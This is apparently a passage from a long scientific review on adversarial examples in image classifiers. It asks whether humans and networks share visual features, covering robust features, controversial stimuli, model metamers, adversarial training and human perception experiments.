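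A person would also sort these images by brightness, agreeing with the network on nearly all of the unattacked images and disagreeing on nearly all of the attacked ones. So disagreement on adversarial examples doesn't prove that a network lacks the cue people use. The network may have learned that cue but also picked up many irrelevant patterns while memorising its training set.

Nakkiran calls the original definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous" for a related reason. Any robust feature, such as pointed ears, becomes non-robust if we add a term that is near zero in ordinary photographs but that an attack can change greatly in either direction. The combined feature still predicts cats as well as the ears do. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but say the fixed-rule experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. If an attack had changed only the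 added term, the new network would have learned to connect pointed ears with the wrong label.

This argument shows that at least some non-robust features are useful in their own right, but not that every attack works through them. People and networks might both use the ears and differ only in the useless term. They would then agree on ordinary cats for the same reason and disagree only after an attack.

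### What leaks into a faint perturbation

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether faint perturbations also contain weak traces of robust features. He took ten features that small changes demonstrably can't reverse, trained a simple classifier on those features alone using the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested it on normal ones. It got 23.5 per cent right when the wrong labels had been random, but only 6.8 per cent, below chance, when they had followed a fixed rule. (He sets the 23.5 per cent against a total of 88, which appears to be the figure for restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3.)

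Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. An attack towards "cat" moves a picture of a dog from −1 to −0.9. The picture still shows a dog, but it is now slightly more cat-like on a measure that people might use too. If the labels are random, these small shifts are the only connection between the feature and the label, and a network can learn from them. But if the labels follow a fixed rule, the much larger difference between real cats and dogs points to the wrong label and outweighs the shifts.

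The same thing may have happened to people in the vase experiments. They rarely misclassified a perturbed vase, but they leaned slightly towards the attacker's category when they compared two versions of it. A small shift in a robust feature would have this effect, because it is too small to change what the picture shows but can sway a choice between two otherwise identical pictures. The network's label might flip mainly because of non-robust patterns that people don't use.

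If that is right, people and the network would be swayed by the same perturbation for largely different reasons. Both would still use the robust feature, since the attack shifted it to raise the network's score, but it would contribute very little to the network's mistake. Adversarially trained networks could help test this, because their training discourages them from using the non-robust patterns.

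Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, because a more complex classifier might find more leakage. His result still shows that a small perturbation can carry a robust cue, so we can't tell from how faint a perturbation is whether a robust or a non-robust feature influenced people.

### Learning from ordinary mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubts that the attacks were needed to produce the result. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was about 63 per cent accurate, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, with their wrong labels and the images unaltered. A new network trained on these classified 49.7 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

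Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another network's answers. The first network's mistakes contained some of what it had learned about frogs. He also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using only pictures of clothes that another network had labelled as digits, such as a dress labelled "8". The new network classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly.

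Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network distils the old network's features. A mediocre network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on that wrong label will learn the same association, and will often classify real frogs correctly. They add that their experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights.

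Zhou and Firestone's participants, like Wallace's second network, had to make sense of another system's mistakes. Most people could guess that a network had called a horse on grass a frog because of the green, and they would be right. But green is a very coarse cue. Networks can learn a lot from such cues, so a pattern can help a network classify new photographs without separating frogs from other green things.

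Wallace's result therefore weakens the case that the relabelling experiment must depend on patterns people can't see, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. Nakkiran's perturbed pictures also had labels that matched the attacked network's answers, yet a new network learned almost nothing correct from them, so something about the content of the ordinary attacks must matter.

### Do other ways of learning find the same patterns?

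Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that every network in the relabelling experiment learned the same way, by matching photographs to labels. They argue that if the patterns are real features of frogs, they should also be useful to a network that learns from photographs in some other way.

Li and colleagues made a "robust" set of training images, which kept the features an adversarially trained network uses, and a "non-robust" set, which kept those an ordinary network uses. They then trained a network on each set with each of three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise that two altered copies came from the same photograph. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches. In diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise. After training, they fitted a simple classifier to what each network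 had learned and compared the accuracy with that of a network trained on natural photographs.

A ratio of 1 means the restricted images were as useful as natural photographs. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including training with labels, was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Guessing would give a ratio of at least 0.1. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, the non-robust set had a ratio of 0.645 for training with labels but only 0.141 for diffusion. The robust set had ratios of 0.880 for training with labels and 0.861 for diffusion.

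Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the design was the same.

The results are striking, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that a feature is real only if other methods can use it too. The red stitching on a baseball helps distinguish it from other balls, and would be a real property of baseballs even if it didn't help fill in a missing patch of sky. The failure of three other methods to use a pattern shows that its usefulness is limited, but the pattern could still be present in photographs of frogs.

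The narrower finding matters more for the comparison with people, because people don't learn to see by matching millions of photographs to a fixed list of labels. If even networks of the same design share few non-robust patterns after learning in different ways, we should expect people to share few of them with networks. That fits people's weak response to adversarial examples made for standard networks.

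Robust features may not be the ones people use. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on a robust dataset produced a network that resisted attacks, but Li and colleagues found little of this resistance when they used a stronger attack. A feature that looks sensible to people and works for several kinds of learning may still not make a network see as people do.

### Patterns made by the observer

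A pattern that a network uses could be an artefact, which is a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes what it receives. Both sides of this debate tend to assume that a pattern is either a real property of the photographs or a meaningless quirk. An approaching ambulance's siren sounds higher to us than it does to the driver. The higher pitch isn't a property of the siren, but it reliably indicates that the ambulance is approaching. A network's layers might likewise turn photographs of frogs into a pattern that predicts "frog" very well, although nothing on a frog corresponds to it.

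The relabelling experiment can't rule out artefacts, because an artefact can be useful on new photographs as long as a similar network processes them. One way to look for artefacts is to change the network's design or how it learns. The patterns in these experiments persisted when the design changed, but mostly not when the learning method did. If they are artefacts, they probably come more from learning to assign labels than from any particular arrangement of layers.

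Human vision has artefacts of its own, including many visual illusions, so people and networks could agree on an adversarial image because they share an artefact. Similarly, two cameras with the same lens will show the same flare when pointed at the sun. The matching flare is good evidence that the lenses are alike, but it is no evidence of a ring of light in the sky.

If a pattern is real and useful, two very different systems may both find it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they work in the same way. A shared response to an artefact is better evidence of similar processing, much as two students who make the same odd mistake in an exam arouse more suspicion than two who give the same correct answer. Animals and man-made things differ in curvature, and almost any system that learned from pictures of them could discover this, so a shared response to curvature is weak evidence of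 similar processing.

An artefact peculiar to networks would make them disagree with people, even if both otherwise relied on the same properties of the object. The artefact may still be useful to someone who only wants to sort photographs, as long as it predicts the label. But someone who wants to explain how people recognise frogs needs to know whether human vision produces it too.

### Looking like a bagel

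According to Zhou and Firestone, networks' answers seem so alien because a network that must pick a label can't express the difference between looking like something and looking to be it. A snakeskin shoe resembles a snake, and a rubber duck resembles a duck, but nobody expects either to move. Zhou and Firestone think the golden blob does look like a bagel, at least more than it looks like a baseball or a roof, and suggest that adversarial images "truly do share core visual features" with the things networks label them as.

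This is a good defence of the network's answer for the blob. It makes calling a flat pattern a bagel seem less absurd, and it explains why people who would never say "bagel" unprompted choose the word from a list. But the lack of a "none of these" option is only part of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues left a network free to reject every digit, and it still labelled most of their noise images as digits.

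The defence also requires the image to look more like the network's choice than like any other label on the list, and to people it often doesn't. When Dujmović and colleagues offered other labels that fitted the glowing orange curve and similar images, people chose the network's label only slightly more often than chance. They understood that an image can look like something without being it, but disagreed about what these images looked like.

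The distinction between what a picture looks like and what it looks to be does little to explain errors on perturbed photographs. A perturbed photograph of a vase both looks like a vase and looks to be one. "Vase" is on the list of labels and is still the best match, so a lack of suitable labels doesn't explain why a network answers "cat". Zhou and Firestone's explanation works best for images that show no object, and for attacks such as the toaster sticker that add a small picture of the target.

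Even where people and a network agree that something looks like a bagel, the distinction leaves open which pattern each of them relied on.

### Matching answers and matching workings

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* warns against reading too much into different answers, because two systems can share an underlying ability (competence) and still perform differently on an unfair test.

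Similar answers can also mislead, because two systems with little in common may give the same response when the wrong option is easy to rule out. Giving people a short list of options makes the test fairer to them, but it also makes agreement easier to get. A fair test of whether people and a network share a feature has to avoid being misled by either different or similar answers.

Predicting people's answers well, even on thousands of photographs, isn't enough to show that a network works as they do. Dujmović and colleagues mention an extreme case from a separate experiment with CIFAR-10, in which a single pixel in each picture indicated its category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify them by that pixel alone. On new pictures with the right pixels, such a network would give the same answers as a careful person nearly every time. But if we put the ship pixel in a picture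 of a frog, the network would change its answer and the person wouldn't.

A researcher who uses networks to model vision could reasonably argue that every model gets some details wrong, and that a network which predicts people's answers is a better starting point than one which doesn't. But correct predictions are stronger evidence that the network uses the same features as people when the test images are more varied. In ordinary photographs, a cat's curves, fur and ears tend to appear together, along with certain furniture, so a network can predict people's answers using any of them. Correct predictions on images with the fur removed, or with the fur kept and the outline changed, are therefore much better evidence than correct predictions on a thousand more ordinary photographs.

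Such changes can also give indirect evidence about internal representations. Dujmović and colleagues want models that, like human vision, code the relations between an object's parts and recognise features regardless of their position, size or left-right reflection. Suppose a curve near the top of a vase makes both people and a network more inclined to answer "cat". We could move the curve, enlarge it or mirror it. If people still treated it as a sign of a cat, but it no longer affected the network's answer after a shift of one pixel, then people and the network would be representing the curve differently, even though they ​had given the same answer to the original picture.

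## What happens on images designed to test for shared features?

Moving or mirroring a curve on a vase tests a cue that a researcher has already thought of. People and networks may also use different patterns that nobody has named, so some researchers use the networks to create test images. They make images that two networks label differently, or images that a network responds to in the same way as a photograph, and then ask people what they show.

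### Why ordinary attacks are a poor test

Anyone who makes an ordinary adversarial example has to assume what the right answer is, usually that a perturbed vase is still a vase. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that this assumption is safe only for very small perturbations. If the perturbation is large, people may agree with the network's new label, in which case the network hasn't made a mistake.

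Ordinary attacks also do little to distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose one network recognises cats by their outlines and another by a fine texture, and the same perturbation makes both label a vase "cat". People still say "vase", so both networks are wrong, and the result doesn't show which is closer to human vision.

Tests on ordinary photographs can even make the less humanlike of two networks seem more humanlike. Golan and colleagues imagine that owners photograph pets with their phones while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network can tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. That network might match people's answers more often than one that uses the animals' bodies, even though the second has more in common with people.

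### Images that two networks label differently

Golan and colleagues propose testing people on controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks label differently. For example, network A might label an image "7" while network B labels it "3". A person can't agree with both networks, so her answer counts against at least one of them. If she sees no digit, her answer counts against both.

They replaced softmax with a separate output for each digit, so a network could report several digits or none. They then gave each image $x$ the score

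$$c(x) = \min\{\,P_A(7\mid x),\; 1-P_A(3\mid x),\; P_B(3\mid x),\; 1-P_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. Suppose A gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and "3" a probability of 0.10, while B gives "3" 0.90 and "7" 0.40. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, so the score is 0.60, and raising it requires lowering B's probability for "7". Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score (in practice, a smoother version of it). They counted an image as controversial enough if its score reached 0.75.

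They did this for nine programs that read handwritten digits and seven that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, using 20 images for each pair of programs. Thirty people rated the digit images, and two groups of 30 each rated a separate set of small photographs. The images also included some ordinary test images. For every image, participants rated how likely it was to contain each digit or category, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so people could reject every answer, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

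Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's ratings with each program's probabilities. Even a perfect model of human vision would not reach a correlation of 1, because people's ratings differ, so the researchers also correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's as a benchmark.

### Which networks came closest to people?

For digits, the best program was Analysis by Synthesis. It has a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. An ordinary classifier has no such model, so it can confidently label an image a 7 even when it looks very different from a normal 7.

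When Golan and colleagues generated images to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, most of the images looked meaningless, although each classifier confidently reported a digit. One of these classifiers still reported digits in unrecognisable images even though its training had included pictures without digits. When they generated images to make an ordinary classifier disagree with Analysis by Synthesis, the images almost always showed a recognisable digit, the one that Analysis by Synthesis reported.

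Analysis by Synthesis doesn't work well on photographs. The best program on photographs was JEM-20, which was trained both to label them and to estimate how likely an image is to be real. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary classifiers. JEM-20 has the same layers as one of those ordinary classifiers, so its lead over that network must come from its training or from an extra step that refines its input before it classifies the image.

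The ranking changed with the images, as the camera example would lead us to expect. On ordinary photographs alone, an ordinary classifier, VGG-16, best predicted people's ratings. On the controversial images alone, JEM-20 was not reliably better than the adversarially trained networks.

No program predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants did. A program's score also depends on which programs it is compared with, because every controversial image targets a weakness in at least one of the programs tested. A program that scores well when compared with poor programs may score much worse when compared with better ones.

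### Images that a network can't tell apart

Tests with controversial stimuli compare only final answers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked at the layers between the image and the answer. A classifier has to discard information to assign a label. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers just before it assigns the label. If it discards the same information as people do, such as the exact lighting, then people should see the same kind of object in two images that the network represents identically.

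In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some layer of a network. Feather and colleagues made them like this:

1. Run a photograph, of an elephant for example, through the network and record the activity at the chosen layer.
2. Run an image of random noise through the network and measure how far its activity at that layer differs.
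3. Adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat until it has almost gone.

A metamer was kept only if the network activity it produced matched the photograph's far better than the activity from two random photographs matches, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Each layer takes its input from earlier ones, so once one layer matches, all the later ones match too. If the photograph is labeled an elephant, the metamer must therefore be labeled an elephant as well.

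About 20 people took part in each experiment and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Metamers matched at an early layer looked much like the original photograph, and people recognised them. In all ten standard networks, recognition fell from layer to layer and came close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no detectable pattern.

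Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Neither change made the networks match people, which suggests that a stronger shape bias is not enough.

An unrecognisable metamer doesn't show that people and the network share no cues. Suppose a network recognises trucks only by counting square corners. An image with the same number of corners scattered at random would be a metamer of a truck for this network. People wouldn't see a truck in it, although they may well use corners as one of their cues. The metamer shows that the network doesn't use something people need, here the corners' positions. Feather and colleagues likewise say that the brain may contain the representation a failed network uses, but that this representation can't be enough to explain recognition. Passing the test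 wouldn't prove much either, since a program that copied its input would pass.

### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that people recognised best tended to be the ones other networks recognised best. So the image changes that don't affect a network's response are often specific to that network.

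Perhaps each person, like each network, ignores some things that no one else does. We can't check, because we can't make metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition doesn't require these peculiarities, since some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them. But no change they tried removed them completely.

If metamers look like noise because of the peculiarities of one network, matching several networks at once should make them look more natural. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but metamers made for several convolutional networks together could look natural and show a recognisable object. However, this may be simply because each added network puts more constraints on the image. With enough constraints of almost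 any kind, only an image close to the original photograph would satisfy them all. A fairer comparison would match the same number of values within a single network.

Adversarial training was the most consistently helpful change in Feather and colleagues' visual networks. In every version they tried, it made the metamers more recognisable, though people still found those from late layers harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect.

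The networks that resisted attacks best didn't have the most recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance to attacks and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically reliable. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well, and one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. So something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but resistance to attacks doesn't fully explain the effect.

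### How training on attacks changes a network

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for a perturbation whose overall size may not exceed $r$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training alternates between two steps:

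1. Hold the weights fixed and search for the perturbation that does the most damage to the network's answer (the maximum inside the brackets).
2. Hold the perturbed photograph fixed and adjust the weights so that the network gives it the correct label (the minimum outside).

The invented example of pointed ears (a robust feature) and a faint texture (a non-robust one) also shows why this might make attacks more meaningful to people. Suppose a network adds the ear measure to twice the texture measure and classifies the image as a cat if the total is positive. A typical dog scores −0.8 for ears and −0.5 for texture, for a total of −1.8. An attack of the permitted size can shift the ears by 0.1 and the texture by 1, so the total becomes −0.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the network classifies the dog as a cat.

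Step 2 now penalises the network for relying on the texture. If the texture's weight falls to zero, the attacked dog scores −0.7 and the network classifies it correctly again. To get the answer "cat", an attacker must now raise the ear feature above zero, which takes an attack more than eight times as large. An attack ten times as large would move it from −0.8 to 0.2, but would have to draw pointed ears to do so. On the original network, the same large attack would gain 20 points from the texture for every point from the ears, so it would change almost only the texture.

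Random perturbations don't have the same effect because they rarely line up with the texture, so the network keeps using it.

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) call this property "perceptually aligned gradients". The gradient is the list of pixel changes that would raise a score fastest, and it is aligned when those changes look meaningful to people. The ear example can't be the whole explanation. If it were, we would expect more robust networks to be more human-like, but Feather and colleagues found no reliable sign of that among their adversarially trained networks.

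### Turning a dog into a frog

If attacks on adversarially trained networks really do draw features such as ears, they should change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, another version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They used several ResNet-50 networks that differed only in whether, and how strongly, they had been adversarially trained, so any difference in the effect on people must come from that training.

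The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then had unlimited time to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some perturbations were meant only to make the network misclassify the picture, while others were meant to make it choose a particular wrong class, such as "frog" for a photograph of a dog.

Gaziv and colleagues limited the size of each perturbation. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By this measure, an all-black image and an all-white one are about 388 apart, and two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The largest perturbations in their main results had a size of 30. Random changes of that size don't stop people from recognising objects.

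On the 0-to-255 scale, a perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by about 20 levels. If it changes only a tenth of the values, it can change each by about 62. The perturbations on the vases had a size of at most 3 when each pixel value could change by up to two levels, and at most 24 when the limit was 16. So the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues used were small next to the difference between two photographs, but larger than any on the vases.

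When an adversarially trained network guided perturbations of size 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original category. A perturbation that simply destroyed the picture would have about the same effect, because people guessing among nine categories would miss the original one 89 per cent of the time.

Damage to the original image can't fully explain the effect of the targeted perturbations, because people chose the target class 60 per cent of the time, where chance was 11 per cent. If we assume that people either saw the target or guessed at random, they saw it in about 55 per cent of the pictures. The same calculation gives 4 per cent for the vases with the faintest perturbations. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 had no targeted effect, although a choice among nine categories might not reveal a slight bias like the one people showed when they compared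 two vases.

All nine categories are animals, so people can't have achieved this by telling organic shapes from angular ones. Less general cues, such as a crab's many legs, could help, but people named the right animal so often that they must have had fairly specific evidence.

The search changed pixels to raise the network's score, with no person guiding it. Unlike the indirect encoding used for the patterned fooling images, it did not favour legible pictures. If the changes look like a frog to people, it is because frog-like patterns raise the network's score for "frog". The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55 per cent) and on images of random noise (70 per cent), although the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

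Gaziv and colleagues found only a partial match between people and a second copy of the adversarially trained network, trained from different starting weights. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large before their answers changed as often as the network's. The disruption barely depended on viewing time, at least between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, unlike the effect of the 2018 attacks with brief exposures.

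### Teaching people to recognise moths

Networks that can make a dog look like a frog might also make a dog easier to recognise. Talbot, Gaziv, DiCarlo and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to alter animal photographs so that the correct category scored higher. People saw each photograph for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They were right 75 per cent of the time with the originals and up to 84 per cent with the enhanced versions. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect on accuracy, although they altered the photographs more than the network did.

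The network's score for the correct category also predicted which pictures people would get right. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the picture that was answered correctly has the higher score about 72 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared features than the enhancement, because it may only reflect how difficult the photographs are.

Talbot and colleagues then taught people unfamiliar categories, including four species of moth and four kinds of skin lesion. Participants usually learned random Greek names, so the names gave no hints. They had 128 training trials with feedback, then 40 test trials with unaltered, randomly chosen pictures. Some groups trained on enhanced pictures, some on pictures that the network scored as easy, and some on both. The table shows each group's test accuracy, where chance was 25 per cent.

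| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| enhanced, with the strongest enhancement first | 58% | 45% |
| enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| unaltered, with the easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| unaltered and easier on average, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| enhanced and easier, with both effects fading | 60% | 47% |

The full method also shortened training by 20 to 23 per cent and helped people classify images of colon tissue. But it was not reliably better than enhancement alone or than easier pictures in shuffled order.

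The groups that trained only on enhanced pictures provide the best evidence about shared features. They did better on unaltered pictures, so the network must have strengthened a feature that real moths have and people can learn to use. In one species, the network enlarged the distinctive spot on each wing. For skin lesions, the benefit appeared only when the strongest enhancement came first.

An enhancement can also help by removing distractions. In one picture of an antelope, the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. Some strongly enhanced images of harmless moles turned into smooth, uniform blobs. Smoothness does help distinguish these moles from melanoma, whose borders tend to be irregular, but the enhanced images hide how varied harmless moles are. A feature that people and a network share can therefore still give a poor picture of the category.

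### When two adversarially trained networks disagree

Given these results, we might expect people to agree with adversarially trained networks on most images. Reznik and colleagues tested four such networks on controversial stimuli. They made 1,008 images, each of which two of the networks put in different categories. The images they made with a picture-generating program all contained object-like forms, unlike most of the controversial stimuli made for ordinary digit classifiers.

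Sixty people judged what the images showed, and none of the four networks agreed with them significantly more often than chance. But participants who had seen the same image were good at predicting each other's answers, so the images weren't simply ambiguous.

If agreement means siding with one network's category over the other's, the chance-level figure shows only that no network was closer to people than its rivals. Every point for one network is then a point against its opponent, so the networks must average 50 per cent however human-like they are. The existence of such images does count against all the networks, because on each image two networks gave conflicting answers, so at least one must have disagreed with a judgement that people largely shared.

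This is compatible with the frogs that Gaziv and colleagues produced. Suppose we want an image that network A labels "bird" and network B labels "fish". Adding feathers won't work, because feathers would raise both networks' scores for "bird". The search has to find patterns that the two networks respond to differently. If adversarially trained networks share some features with people and with each other, controversial stimuli will largely exclude those features and rely on ones peculiar to each network. An ordinary targeted attack can use the shared features freely.

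### Do attacks fall on the parts people use?

Most networks have not gone through adversarial training, but they have become much more accurate. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked whether greater accuracy has had an effect similar to that of adversarial training. For each of 283 networks, they searched for the smallest perturbation to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that would change the network's answer. They then compared the location of the perturbation with a map of the parts people consider important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

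More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a rank correlation of 0.70), but these perturbations overlapped less with the parts people use (−0.53). The average correlation between the perturbation and the human map was 0.38 for a network that was 79 per cent accurate and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at almost 90 per cent. The attack on the most accurate network therefore tended to fall on parts that people consider less important.

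A change in network design may explain part of this trend. Attacks on self-attention networks required larger perturbations and overlapped less with the human maps than attacks on convolutional networks did. If the most accurate networks in the sample were mostly self-attention networks, accuracy itself might not be the cause.

The measure also records only where a perturbation falls, not what it looks like. An attack could cover a monkey's face with marks that mean nothing to people, or make the face harder to recognise without making it look like anything else. To find out whether overlap matters, researchers would have to show people the attacked pictures, as Gaziv and colleagues did.

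Linsley and colleagues also tested a training method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network when the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from those on the human maps. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any others, including adversarially trained ones. A ResNet-50 trained this way was also about 14 percentage points more accurate than an adversarially trained one, although smaller attacks could mislead it. The better match is partly expected, because the networks had trained on human maps of the same kind. The result still shows that a network doesn't have to rely on parts that people ignore to be more accurate.

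### Newer and larger models

Later tests on large models also suggest that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it resembles people. According to *LAION-C*, the best vision models now recognise heavily distorted images better than people do. A few years earlier, people were far ahead, so any improvement brought a network's results closer to theirs, but once a network has overtaken people, further improvement widens the gap.

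*More Accurate, Less Human* compares 45 models with published data on how people group what they see. The tasks include recognising silhouettes and finding the mark whose colour differs from the others. The models range from ordinary classifiers to commercial vision-language models, which reply in words to a question about a picture. Several of the commercial models matched people considerably less well than their accuracy on standard tests would suggest. These tasks don't involve attacks, so the mismatch extends beyond images made to mislead a model.

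Vision-language models also remain vulnerable to attacks made on much older networks. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a test in which twelve vision-language models had to name, in one word, the main object in images perturbed using a ResNet-50. Some of the perturbations misled the models, and a technique for improving transfer made the attacks more effective on both open and commercial models. Because the models could answer with any word, a closed list of labels can't explain their mistakes.

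If perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 mislead a modern vision-language model, the two models must respond to some of the same patterns. People in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues hardly responded to perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that machines share patterns that people mostly ignore, because the attacks were different.

Gaziv and colleagues got opposite results from the same design when networks were trained differently, so we can't assume that a large model shares people's features just because some networks do. Researchers could run the same experiment on a vision-language model whose weights are public. They would perturb a photograph of a dog until the model answered "frog", then ask people what they saw. They would compare those answers with the ones people give for images perturbed by the same amount using a ResNet-50, with and without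 adversarial training.
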